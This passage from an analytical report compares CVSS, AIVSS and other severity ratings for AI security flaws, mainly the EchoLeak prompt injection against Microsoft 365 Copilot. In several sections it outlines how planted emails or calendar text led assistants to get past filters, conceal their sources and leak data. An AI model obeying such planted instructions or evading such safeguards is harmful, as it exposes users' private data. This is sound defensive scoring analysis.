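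Many readers will see only the 9.3, because NVD publishes base scores but not temporal ones. Both scores are correct. The 9.3 base score rates the flaw itself, while the 8.1 temporal score also takes into account that Microsoft had fixed it and knew of no public exploit.

### Does an employee's question count as user interaction?

Under version 3.1, User Interaction has only two values. It is None if the attacker can exploit the flaw at will, and Required if another user, or a process that the user starts, has to take part.

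Microsoft scored User Interaction for EchoLeak as None, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212* (2025) likewise describes the attack as working "without any user interaction". The argument for None, which is also the usual argument for calling such attacks zero-click, is that the employee did nothing for the attacker and would have asked the question anyway. On this view, using Copilot is part of the system's normal operation.

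But the definition depends on whether the attacker could succeed without the user's action, not on whether that action was unusual or careless. EchoLeak's attacker could not, because Copilot retrieved the email only when an employee asked a question, which makes the retrieval a process the user starts.

Required therefore fits the wording better. It lowers exploitability from 3.887 to 2.835, so the base score is 1.08 × (2.835 + 4.717) = 8.157, which rounds up to 8.2.

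Choosing Required, however, treats a routine question the same way as a click on a stranger's link, although training can help only against the click. An analyst who considers this difference important might choose None instead, even though None isn't accurate either. Version 3.1 has no other values, and choosing Required rather than None lowers EchoLeak's severity from Critical to High.

### How complex was the attack?

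In CVSS 3.1, Attack Complexity is High when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so the attacker must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack against the target. One example in the specification is having to overcome advanced exploit defences. Attack Complexity is Low when the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly without special conditions.

Aim Labs had to get past a classifier, two filters and a content security policy, which supports rating Attack Complexity as High. The attack also depended partly on chance, because an attacker can't fully control the model's behaviour or the retrieval step.

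The argument for Low is that the attacker had to solve most of these problems only once. Microsoft ran the same service for its customers, so an attacker could have reused a working email against many organisations with little or no extra effort. CISA's assessment in the GCVE entry supports this view by marking EchoLeak as automatable. An attack that can be automated across many targets probably needs little preparation for each one.

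These arguments are fairly evenly balanced under version 3.1. A measured success rate would help decide between them, but Ravia doesn't give one. The attack would fit the description of Low if the email worked nearly every time, but not if it worked once in 50 attempts.

Setting Attack Complexity to High lowers exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 7.5. If the analyst also sets User Interaction to Required, exploitability falls to 1.620. The calculation is then 1.08 × (1.620 + 4.717) = 6.844, which rounds up to 6.9, the highest score in the Medium band.

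An analyst who changes both User Interaction and Attack Complexity needs a separate reason for each. The employee's question justifies only the change to User Interaction, because CVSS 3.1 excludes user interaction from Attack Complexity. The need to get past Microsoft's controls can justify the change to Attack Complexity, which makes 6.9 a defensible score.

### Why NVD gave EchoLeak 7.5

Another score of 7.5 comes from NVD, which accepted Microsoft's values for user interaction and complexity but changed Scope to Unchanged and Integrity to None. With Scope Unchanged, the formula for impact is simply 6.42 times the combined loss, and the base score is the sum of impact and exploitability without the factor of 1.08:

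6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Each of NVD's changes has a noticeable effect by itself. Changing only Scope gives 8.2, and changing only Integrity gives 8.6.

Scope is Changed when the harm reaches resources managed by a different security authority from the one that manages the vulnerable component. The flaw was in Copilot, but the stolen emails and files came from services such as Outlook and SharePoint, which people also use without Copilot. This supports Microsoft's choice of Changed. NVD's choice of Unchanged is also defensible. Copilot was allowed to read everything it leaked, and the customer's organisation managed the permissions for all of these services together, so an analyst could reasonably treat all of Microsoft 365 as being under one authority.

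Microsoft's Integrity rating of Low seems right, although the CVE's one-sentence description mentions only the disclosure of information, which fits None. Ravia's account shows that the attacker also changed the answer the employee received, by making Copilot add an image and leave the malicious email out of its list of sources.

The table compares these readings. The last row combines NVD's choices with User Interaction Required.

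| Reading of EchoLeak | Values that differ from Microsoft's | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's | None | 3.887 | 4.717 | 9.3 | Critical |
| The employee's question counts as interaction | UI:R | 2.835 | 4.717 | 8.2 | High |
| Bypassing the controls counts as complexity | AC:H | 2.221 | 4.717 | 7.5 | High |
| Both of these count | UI:R, AC:H | 1.620 | 4.717 | 6.9 | Medium |
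| NVD's | S:U, I:N | 3.887 | 3.595 | 7.5 | High |
| NVD's, with the question counting as interaction | UI:R, S:U, I:N | 2.835 | 3.595 | 6.5 | Medium |

Two of the readings give 7.5, one because the attack is harder and the other because it does less harm, so the number alone doesn't show which the analyst meant. Copies of the data may also show the wrong number. At least one public database incorrectly lists 9.3 under NIST's name.

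The last row also helps explain why SearchLeak, the one-click Copilot flaw from 2026, scored 6.5. The required click, which The Next Web gave as the reason, can account for only 1.1 of the 2.8 points between that score and EchoLeak's published 9.3. Adding a required click to EchoLeak's published vector lowers the score only to 8.2, so the analyst must have chosen other values differently too. Adding a required click to NVD's values for EchoLeak produces exactly 6.5.

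### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 replaces several choices that caused difficulty in version 3.1. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* adds a metric called Attack Requirements, introduces two new values for User Interaction, and removes Scope.

EchoLeak does not appear to have a widely used official version 4.0 score. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed its version 4.0 severity as "Pending analysis" in a record it last changed in August 2025. Analysts can still work out a score by applying the new definitions to the facts of the case.

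#### User Interaction

CVSS version 4.0 splits the User Interaction value Required into Passive and Active. Passive covers limited, unintentional interaction with the vulnerable system and the attacker's content, without the user overriding any protection. Active covers specific, conscious actions, such as importing a file in a particular way or dismissing a security warning. None still covers attacks that need no one except the attacker, such as sending packets to a target system.

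One of FIRST's examples of Passive closely resembles EchoLeak. An attacker plants malicious content on a legitimate website, and the content takes effect during ordinary browsing, when an unsuspecting user's browser displays the page. In EchoLeak, the attacker planted an email in a mailbox, and it took effect when an employee used Copilot in an ordinary way.

Passive is clearly the best User Interaction value for EchoLeak. One could argue for None, because Passive requires interaction with the attacker's content as well as the system, and the employee never saw the email. But FIRST also counts running an application that loads a malicious program the attacker has planted, and the user need not see that program either. Passive should also suit other attacks that a routine request triggers, such as ShadowLeak and the Gemini calendar flaw. For an attack on an agent that reads each email on arrival,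 the right value would be None because no user takes part.

#### Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements

CVSS version 4.0 splits the old Attack Complexity metric in two. Attack Complexity now covers only security measures that the attacker must get around. Attack Requirements covers other conditions that arise naturally from how the system is deployed and run, such as a race condition, where the attack works only if two events happen in the right order.

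According to FIRST, an attack always fails if the attacker does nothing about a security measure that makes Attack Complexity High. If the obstacle is instead a condition that makes Attack Requirements Present, the attack may occasionally succeed anyway.

This distinction separates the obstacles in EchoLeak quite well. The attacker could not have received any data through the image, however often they tried, without a way past the link and image filters and the content security policy. These were security measures built into the product, so they point to High for Attack Complexity. Retrieval was not a security measure, but it fits the description of Attack Requirements, because an ordinary email about one subject would have reached Copilot's prompt only when an employee happened to ask about that subject. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in one long email.

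There are reasons to choose Low for Attack Complexity and None for Attack Requirements. FIRST tells analysts to choose Low for a flaw that gives "repeatable, deterministic success", however much the attacker needs to know, and to assume that the attacker understands the system's default defences. If Aim's finished email got past the filters every time without changes for each victim, an analyst could call the complexity Low. An analyst could also argue that the gaps in the filters were part of the flaw, since Microsoft gave one CVE to the whole chain, and that a flaw should not score lower because it includes more than one mistake. Attack Requirements is None if the attack works under all or most circumstances, but Ravia doesn't give the success rate needed to decide this.

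EchoLeak's Attack Complexity is more naturally scored as High. FIRST's main example of High is an attacker who needs additional methods to bypass security measures, and Aim Labs needed an unusual notation and a trusted Microsoft service to do this. The value for Attack Requirements is less certain, but it doesn't change the score if Attack Complexity is High.

An organisation's decision to connect Copilot to its work data is not an Attack Requirement, because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. If a company has added its own filter for outside email, analysts account for it in the Environmental metrics instead.

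#### Which system is vulnerable?

Instead of setting Scope, an analyst now rates confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and once for any "subsequent" systems that the attack also harms (SC, SI and SA).

The analyst must start by deciding where one system ends and another begins. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies, and it counts a product as a system if it serves a purpose for its customer. If one system exists only to serve another, the two count as one. In FIRST's example, a database that only a smart speaker uses is part of the speaker.

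By this definition, any search index that only Copilot uses would be part of Copilot. The mailbox is not, because employees also read their mail in Outlook, and the same applies to files in SharePoint. Copilot is therefore the vulnerable system, and the mail and file services are subsequent systems. This reading is stronger than treating Microsoft 365 as one system, because Microsoft sells Copilot's access to work data as an add-on and most of the stolen material would exist without Copilot. An analyst could also reasonably choose the single-system reading, since customers use Microsoft 365 as a suite with shared permissions.

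Even then, the analyst must decide how much of the loss to count as Copilot's. Copilot's context included the employee's earlier conversation, which could be sensitive, and copies of emails and files from the other services. If the analyst counts the copies as Copilot's information, VC is High. If they count each stolen email only as a loss to the mail service, VC might be Low. FIRST's definition refers to information "managed by the system", which could reasonably include text that Copilot has collected and placed in a prompt.

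### EchoLeak's score under version 4.0

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert comparisons instead of a simple formula that multiplies weights. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity, and experts ranked the sets by comparing representative vectors. Each set has a score, which a short calculation adjusts for the particular vector.

Debian's *constants4.py*, part of a Python version of Red Hat's calculator, contains these scores, and Red Hat (2023) provides the code for the adjustment. FIRST says its official calculator originated in Red Hat's work. FIRST also lists the Python version among its helper libraries but doesn't guarantee their accuracy.

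For the reading best supported by the definitions, the vector is AV:N/AC:H/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:L/VA:N/SC:H/SI:N/SA:N. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Find the set.** Six digits identify it, and a lower digit means greater severity. The first digit is 1 because the attack needs Passive interaction, and the second is 1 because there are obstacles. The third and fourth are also 1, for a serious but not total impact on Copilot and a serious impact on the other services. The last two are 0 because CVSS assumes the worst about threats and an organisation's needs unless someone specifies otherwise. The code is therefore 111100, and the score for this set is 7.4.
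2. **Adjust for the vector's place in the set.** The 7.4 belongs to the most severe vectors in the set, and EchoLeak's is somewhat less severe. In its impact on Copilot, it is two of eight steps below the top, and the gap to the next set is 1.5 points, which gives 0.375. In its impact on the other services, it is four of five steps below the top, with a gap of 1.3 points, which gives 1.04. The calculation averages these with two zeros for the other digits that could still rise, so the reduction is 1.415 ÷ 4 = 0.354.
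3. **Subtract and round.** 7.4 − 0.354 = 7.046, which rounds to 7.0.

EchoLeak would therefore get the lowest score that counts as High. The next table gives the scores for other readings. In every case, the Integrity impact on the vulnerable system is Low, and the only other harm is the confidentiality loss shown in the column headings.

| Interaction and obstacles | Microsoft 365 is one system (VC:H, SC:N) | Copilot and the other services both have a High loss (VC:H, SC:H) | Copilot has a Low loss, the others High (VC:L, SC:H) |
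|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, no obstacles | 8.8 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Passive interaction, no obstacles | 7.1 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| No interaction, AC:H or AT:P | 8.3 | 9.0 | 6.9 |
| Passive interaction, AC:H or AT:P | 6.0 | 7.0 | 4.9 |

The scores in the third and fourth rows stay the same if both AC:H and AT:P apply, because the two metrics share a digit in the code and either value is enough to change it. Analysts who agree that the filters made the attack complex will therefore get the same score, even if they disagree about whether retrieval is an Attack Requirement.

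The score also depends on where an analyst draws the boundary between systems. Moving the serious loss from the vulnerable system to a subsequent one, with everything else the same, lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.7, even though the attacker has stolen the same emails. With Passive interaction and an obstacle, the same change lowers it from 6.0 to 4.9. The more detailed impact metrics make an analyst's assumptions easier to see, but they also give careful analysts another way to disagree.

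The trigger also has a large effect on the score. If a similar flaw affected an agent that processed each email on arrival, the attack would require no user action, and the score in the middle column would rise from 7.0, the bottom of the High band, to 9.0, the bottom of the Critical band.

By comparison, whether the user makes a routine request or clicks a malicious link hardly affects the version 4.0 score, although the vector records the difference. Attacks such as Reprompt and SearchLeak, in which a link submits the attacker's prompt, probably count as Active interaction, because FIRST's examples of Active include submitting a specific string to a web application. Changing EchoLeak's value from Passive to Active leaves its rounded score at 7.0. In the reading that treats Microsoft 365 as one system and assumes no obstacles, the same change lowers the score only from 7.1 to 7.0.

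## Where does CVSS fall short for AI flaws, and where is it only misused?

CVSS has two real gaps for AI flaws. Analysts can't record how often an attack works, and they can't score harmful output that does no damage to data or systems. Two other common objections are that a score leaves out what an agent is connected to and that a fix may leave the cause in place. These problems mostly arise when people quote a base score alone or read too much into it. A fifth objection, that many flaws in hosted services have no CVE, is about the databases, not the scoring. Analysts also disagree about how to score flaws in ordinary software, so EchoLeak's wide range of defensible scores doesn't by itself show that CVSS fails for AI.

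### How much analysts disagree about ordinary software

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 CVSS users score common types of flaw under version 3.1. One was stored cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's script sits on a web page and runs for anyone who opens it. The victim sets off the attack by doing something routine, as an employee does by asking Copilot a question. Only 58% of those who scored this flaw rated User Interaction as Required, and their agreement was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

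FIRST's examples support scoring User Interaction as Required, because the victim has to visit the page. This supports choosing Required for EchoLeak too, but it also shows how many experienced users would choose None.

Scope caused as much trouble. One participant wrote that asking ten people about it gets you "10 coin tosses". For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% Changed.

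When 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again nine months later, 68% of them gave a severity rating different from their first. That presumably counts anyone who changed even one of several ratings, so it doesn't mean that 68% of all ratings changed.

Some of this inconsistency comes from how people use the standard. A typical assessment took five minutes, and more than 30% of participants had never consulted the documentation. Participants who used it while scoring did better, whereas years of experience made no difference. But personal factors like these explained only about 12% of the variation in performance, and Wunder and colleagues attributed more of the inconsistency to the metrics themselves.

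Official scores differ as well. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares the two organisations' values for 40 Microsoft flaws, including EchoLeak. They agreed on 263 of 320 values (82.2%), but only eight flaws had matching values on all eight metrics. They disagreed most often about Scope (13 flaws), compared with seven flaws for User Interaction and none for Attack Vector.

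Microsoft and NIST disagreed on two of EchoLeak's metrics, which was fairly typical of this group, where the average was 1.4. NIST said it changed Scope because it could not identify a security boundary that the attack had crossed, and it gave the same reason for 11 other flaws. In several other cases, NIST raised an impact to High because the description mentioned nothing that would limit the harm. Short descriptions therefore cause disagreements whether or not a flaw involves a language model.

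### Success is probabilistic

No CVSS metric measures the attack success rate. The closest metrics, Attack Complexity and version 4.0's Attack Requirements, each have only two values. With Attack Complexity set to High, EchoLeak scores 7.5 whether its malicious email works once in two attempts or once in a thousand.

One reply is that analysts have for years scored flaws that are unreliable to exploit, such as race conditions that may take many attempts, without using a success rate. If retrying takes the attacker almost no effort and nobody notices the failures, the success rate of a single attempt may not matter much. A severity score is also supposed to describe a reasonable worst case, which includes a determined attacker who has practised.

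This reply works for some targeted attacks but not for a mass email, where the number of victims depends directly on the success rate. The base score also has a problem specific to AI, because it covers only lasting properties and a success rate can change whenever the vendor updates the model, as it did between versions of Claude. The rate would fit better among the Temporal metrics, but none of them covers it.

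The objection therefore applies to the standard itself, but adding a metric for success rate would not be simple. The rates measured for Gemini 4 Argon differed widely between tests, so the metric would have to specify the number of attempts and the kind of attacker. Without those details, analysts would disagree about this value too.

### Severity depends on what the agent is connected to

An assistant connected to a company's email, files and payment system puts far more at risk than one that can read only public web pages. A base score can't reflect this difference between two customers of the same product, but CVSS has Environmental metrics for this purpose. An organisation can use them to rate how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability, and to replace any base value with one that fits its own set-up.

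The effect can be large. Starting from Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak and leaving out the Temporal metrics, three organisations could reach very different scores:

- A company that keeps only routine material within Copilot's reach sets its need for confidentiality to Low. This halves the weight for the confidentiality loss, from 0.56 to 0.28, and the score falls to 7.6.
- A law firm sets the same need to High. This multiplies the weight by 1.5, to 0.84, and the score rises to the maximum of 10.
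- A company that had reliably kept outside email out of Copilot's prompts sets the losses to None, and the score is 0.

Many organisations never make this adjustment. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, only 55% of participants used the Environmental or Temporal scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt base scores with at least one of them. FIRST also states that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, which also depends on factors such as possible financial losses. This objection therefore applies mainly to quoting the base score alone.

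The adjustment is harder to keep up to date for agents than for most software. An employee can connect an assistant to another service in a few minutes, and the organisation's score is then out of date until someone learns of the connection and corrects it.

### A fix may close one route and leave the cause

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform for building AI agents, combined a prompt injection with an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted, as SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The patches don't prevent an agent from following instructions in a stranger's text.

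However, a CVSS score describes only one vulnerability, so the score for one buffer overflow doesn't cover others in the same program. After Apple fixed the parser bug behind FORCEDENTRY, attackers used a similar bug in another image format, and nobody blamed the first bug's score. A customer is wrong to treat a fixed CVE as proof that a product is safe from prompt injection, but that mistake is not a flaw in CVSS.

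Version 3.1 does encourage the mistake in one way, because it multiplies the temporal score by 0.95 when there is an official fix, whether the vendor has removed the cause or only blocked a route of attack. FIRST dropped this adjustment in version 4.0, so under the current version the objection applies only to how people read the score.

### Harmful output may affect no data or system

Barlow (2026) argues in *Beyond CVSS* that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security flaws but not for AI safety findings, such as a chatbot producing hateful or misleading text. A chatbot can produce such text without leaking data, changing records or interrupting a service. Barlow writes for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Her example of a security flaw is a prompt injection that makes a customer-service chatbot reveal another customer's order, which an analyst can score in the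 usual way because the loss of confidentiality is clear.

Barlow's example of a safety finding is a model that produces hateful language on demand. The harm depends on who sees the text and would be much greater in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Environmental metrics wouldn't help, because they measure losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and damage to a company's reputation isn't one of these. Version 4.0 has a Safety metric, but Barlow points out that it covers predictable injury to people when someone exploits a technical flaw.

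Intigriti has a commercial interest in this argument, since it designs severity tables for safety findings with its customers, and the article ends by inviting readers to get in touch. The argument still holds when a user gets a chatbot to write something offensive. CVSS was designed for software flaws, so this is a limit of its scope rather than an error in its scores.

The line between security and safety is less clear for agents. Barlow lists "unsafe tool use" among the safety findings, but an agent that changes a record or sends a payment because of a stranger's email has also damaged data integrity. The altered medical history in Radware's ChatGPT example fits both categories. An analyst could score the changed record under Integrity, but that score wouldn't fully describe the danger of the medical advice that followed.

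This gap matters little for the zero-click flaws researchers have documented so far. In nearly all of them, an outsider steals data or takes control of an agent's actions, and CVSS covers both.

### The study of 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tried to test objections like these with data in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*. They collected 56 attacks from the research literature, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and training data extraction. They scored each attack under CVSS and three other systems (DREAD, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC).

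A study of 56 attacks on language models found little variation in many of the individual metrics and concluded that existing scoring systems can't distinguish well between such attacks. Under CVSS, for example, Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the attacks, and most needed no privileges or user interaction. Attack Complexity varied more, and the researchers considered it suitable for comparing how difficult the attacks are.

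The final CVSS scores varied considerably, however, with the eight prompt injection attacks ranging from 5.9 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). A metric can also be uniform because the attacks really are alike, as when they all target online models over a network.

The study also scored techniques, whereas CVSS is meant for flaws in particular products. The harm from a technique depends on what the attacked product can access. The study scored indirect prompt injection, as Greshake and colleagues described it in 2023, at 5.9 and rated the loss of confidentiality as Low. EchoLeak used the same technique, but Microsoft rated its loss of confidentiality as High because Copilot could read an organisation's emails and files.

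#### Language models as scorers

Scoring 56 attacks under four systems by hand could have taken months or years, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan used GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity. They averaged the three models' values for each metric and reviewed the reasons the models gave. This saved time, but it weakens a conclusion that rests on how much the scores vary:

- The models sometimes repeated values. GPT-4o gave identical OWASP ratings to two different attacks, and changed some of them only when the researchers requested distinct evaluations. Repetition makes attacks look more alike than they are, while a request for distinct scores can create differences that aren't real.
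- Averaging removes some of the extremes, so it tends to reduce the variation that the study set out to measure.
- Llama at first chose Required for User Interaction because it counted the attacker as the user. The researchers corrected it, but they may not have noticed every error of this kind.
- Three of the eight final scores for one type of jailbreak don't match their own vectors. Under the version 3.1 formula, two scores of 7.2 should be 5.8, and a 5.4 should be 3.7. With these corrections, the scores for this type range from 3.7 to 8.2, which is more variation than the study reported.

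The researchers checked their method on nine CVEs from 2014 to 2019, and the models' CVSS vectors matched the official ones for seven. This is weak support, because the official scores had been public for years and the models may have seen them in training. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on more than 31,000 CVEs but left out the CVE numbers, because a model given the number might simply recall the published vector.

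Their results suggest that using three models is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the models tended to get many of the same CVEs wrong and combining their answers helped only slightly. The models did particularly badly on Attack Complexity, the CVSS metric that Mansour Bahar and Wazan found most useful. Always choosing Low would have been right 83.9% of the time, compared with 81.9% for GPT-4o and 77.7% for a version of Llama.

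The study is therefore better evidence about how three language models scored attacks in 2024 than about how well CVSS works. The study's proposal to include success rates in a scoring system is reasonable, but the argument for it doesn't depend on these scores.

### Who assigned the published scores?

Journalists often report a CVSS score without saying who assigned it. For a flaw in an AI product, the score may come from the vendor, a public database or the company that found the flaw. The table compares four cases.

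| Flaw | Published score | Source of the score | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | 9.3 and 7.5 | Microsoft (9.3) and NVD (7.5) | Fixed the flaw and published its own score |
| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | 9.4, originally 9.1 | Apparently Noma Security, the finder | Acknowledged the flaw and released patches |
| CamoLeak, in GitHub Copilot Chat | 9.6 | Legit Security, the finder | Disabled images in the chat |
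| Code execution through Claude Desktop extensions | 10.0 | LayerX, the finder | Declined to fix it |

Noma Security reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that collects potential customers' details through a website form. An outsider without an account could therefore put text into the customer database.

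Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the score rose from 9.1 to 9.4. Under CVSS 3.1, one way to get this increase is to add a Low loss of availability to High losses of confidentiality and integrity. That would be an odd way to describe data theft, but without a vector nobody can tell whether it explains the increase. Salesforce acknowledged the flaw in a statement to Infosecurity Magazine, but that doesn't mean it accepts the 9.4 score.

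In October 2025, Legit Security published CamoLeak, an attack in which hidden text in a proposed code change could make GitHub's assistant leak private code through images. GitHub responded by disabling images in the chat, which suggests it took the report seriously, but not necessarily that it agreed with the CVSS score of 9.6.

The dispute over Claude Desktop is more fundamental because it is about whether there is a flaw at all. LayerX reported in February 2026 that text in a calendar event could lead Anthropic's desktop app to run code on the user's computer through installed extensions. Anthropic considered the attack outside its threat model because users choose which extensions to install and what to let them do, so it declined to fix it. CVSS can't settle whether this is a flaw, because an analyst has to decide that before scoring it.

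LayerX's score of 10.0 is questionable even if Anthropic was wrong, because a 10.0 implies that the user did nothing. The attack began when the user asked Claude to check the calendar and deal with what it found. If this request counts as required user interaction, the highest possible score under version 3.1 is 9.6, which is still Critical.

The three finders all sell security products, and a high score draws attention to their research. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and Microsoft also rated EchoLeak as Critical. But the differences between 9.3, 9.4 and 9.6 mean little, because changing a single metric can move a score by more than a point. A reader can learn more from the vector and from whether anyone independent has checked it.

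### Flaws with no CVE or no second score

A flaw can have a CVSS score without a CVE, but it is then harder to find in the databases that security teams search. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* described ForcedLeak as "CVE-pending" when it became public. A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce Vibes Extension, which customers install themselves, does have a CVE, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-64322* (2025) gives it a score of 5.3. If ForcedLeak never received a CVE, a customer who searches the CVE records for Agentforce will find this less serious flaw but not ForcedLeak.

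Vendors have a reason not to request a CVE for a flaw in a hosted service. A CVE helps customers work out what to patch, and the vendor patches a hosted service itself. But customers may still want to check whether they lost data or compare how often different products have failed. Hosted flaws can receive CVEs, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak did.

The 19 flaws that GCVE lists under prompt injection are a poor guide to how common such flaws are. A vendor can fix a hosted service without announcing it, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, so nobody outside the vendors can tell how many flaws are missing from the list.

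A CVE no longer ensures that NIST will assess the flaw. NIST used to aim to "enrich" every CVE in the NVD with details such as a severity score and the affected products. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and in the first quarter of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

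Since 15 April 2026, NIST has enriched only CVEs that meet its priorities, which include flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in critical software. It still lists the others but doesn't schedule them for enrichment, and it now treats backlogged CVEs from before March 2026 the same way. Anyone can email NIST to request enrichment for a CVE, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

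NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the CVE's issuer, often the vendor, has already provided one. If Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak today, NVD would probably show only Microsoft's 9.3, and customers would not see that other analysts had reached 7.5. If an issuer gives no score and the flaw isn't a priority, NVD may have no score.

Both changes could particularly affect AI flaws. Researchers usually find these flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, so they may not qualify as exploited. Analysts also disagree about basic questions, such as whether a routine request counts as user interaction, so a second opinion would be especially useful.

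Language models could help score vulnerabilities, but they aren't reliable enough to replace analysts. GPT-5, the best overall of the models that Jafarikhah and colleagues tested, matched the published value 89% of the time for User Interaction and 77% for Scope. They attribute some of the errors to CVE descriptions that are ambiguous or leave out important context. EchoLeak's one-sentence description doesn't mention an email or an employee's question, so neither a model nor a person could tell from it whether the attack required user interaction.

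## What do the alternatives to CVSS add?

Four other systems produce very different types of result for EchoLeak. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds points for what an agent can do and scores the flaw at about 7.7 out of 10. Microsoft's severity table rates it Critical. SSVC, a decision tree used by the US government, sets a deadline of between three and 60 days for fixing it, depending on how an analyst answers two disputed questions. EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, gave EchoLeak about 7% in November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed it. None of the four uses a measured attack success rate.

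### AIVSS: extra points for what the agent can do

The latest version of OWASP's AIVSS is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score and adds an "uplift" for the agent that contains it. OWASP's example is SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor by itself.

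The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum comes from ten properties of the agent, each scored 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full). The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if neither exists. The mitigation factor is 1 for absent or ineffective protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong protection.

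EchoLeak has no official CVSS 4.0 score, so an assessor would first have to work one out. The score that best fits FIRST's definitions is 7.0. The table applies OWASP's ten factors to Copilot as it was in early 2025, with a higher value where an assessor could reasonably choose one.

| Factor | Lower value | Higher value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 0.5 | Copilot searched and answered without approval but took no other actions |
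| Tools | 0 | 0 | It could only read |
| Language | 0.5 | 0.5 | Ordinary language controlled searches and answers, not actions |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 | It drew on a wide range of work data |
| Non-Determinism | 0.5 | 1 | Its output varied, and its safeguards had gaps |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 1 | Customers could see little of what it did |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | It remembered the current conversation |
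| Identity | 0 | 0.5 | It took on the permissions of whoever had signed in |
| Multi-Agent | 0 | 0 | It worked alone |
| Self-Modification | 0 | 0 | It could not change its own tools or instructions |
| **Factor sum** | **2.5** | **5.0** | |

Aim Labs' published account counts as a detailed walkthrough, so the threat multiplier is 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1, because the attack got past all of Microsoft's protections. With the lower values, the calculation is:

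1. **Uplift:** (10 − 7.0) × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.73
2. **AIVSS:** (7.0 + 0.73) × 1 = 7.73, which rounds to 7.7 (High)

The higher values double the factor sum but raise the score only to 8.5, which is still High. The choice of CVSS score matters more. Defensible version 4.0 scores for EchoLeak range from 4.9 to 9.2, which give AIVSS scores from 6.1 to 9.4 when the factor sum is 2.5. An organisation that adopts AIVSS therefore still has to decide whether an employee's question counts as interaction and where to draw the boundary between Copilot and the mail service.

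The factors also give little weight to read access, which is what made EchoLeak serious. Copilot scores 0 for Tools because it could only read, but the attacker only needed it to read an organisation's email and files. Read access affects the result only through the CVSS score.

The attack success rate isn't part of the score either. The closest factor, Non-Determinism, covers how much the agent's behaviour varies, so an agent that obeys a malicious email every time could score lower (0) than one that obeys it once in a hundred attempts (1).

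An older AIVSS formula that still circulates online averages the CVSS score with the factor sum. It would give EchoLeak less than 5, so comparing AIVSS scores requires knowing which version produced them.

### Problems with the AIVSS formula

OWASP calls the CVSS score a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can lower the result below it. The maximum score is 10 before mitigation, 8.3 with partial mitigation and 6.7 with strong mitigation. A flaw with any recognised mitigation therefore can't be rated Critical, and one with strong mitigation can't be rated above Medium.

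AIVSS and the CVSS Environmental metrics both lower a score for good protection, which is reasonable, but the AIVSS reduction is the same size whatever the protection does. If a company had reliably kept outside email out of Copilot's prompts, the Environmental metrics would lower EchoLeak's score to 0, while AIVSS would still give 5.2. OWASP set the limit of 0.67 because it believes no mitigation can remove all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

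Some facts can also count twice:

- **Connections to other systems.** OWASP tells assessors to base the CVSS impact on other systems on everything the agent can reach. In its example of tool misuse, an agent's links to internal development systems raise this impact and then count again under Tools and Multi-Agent.
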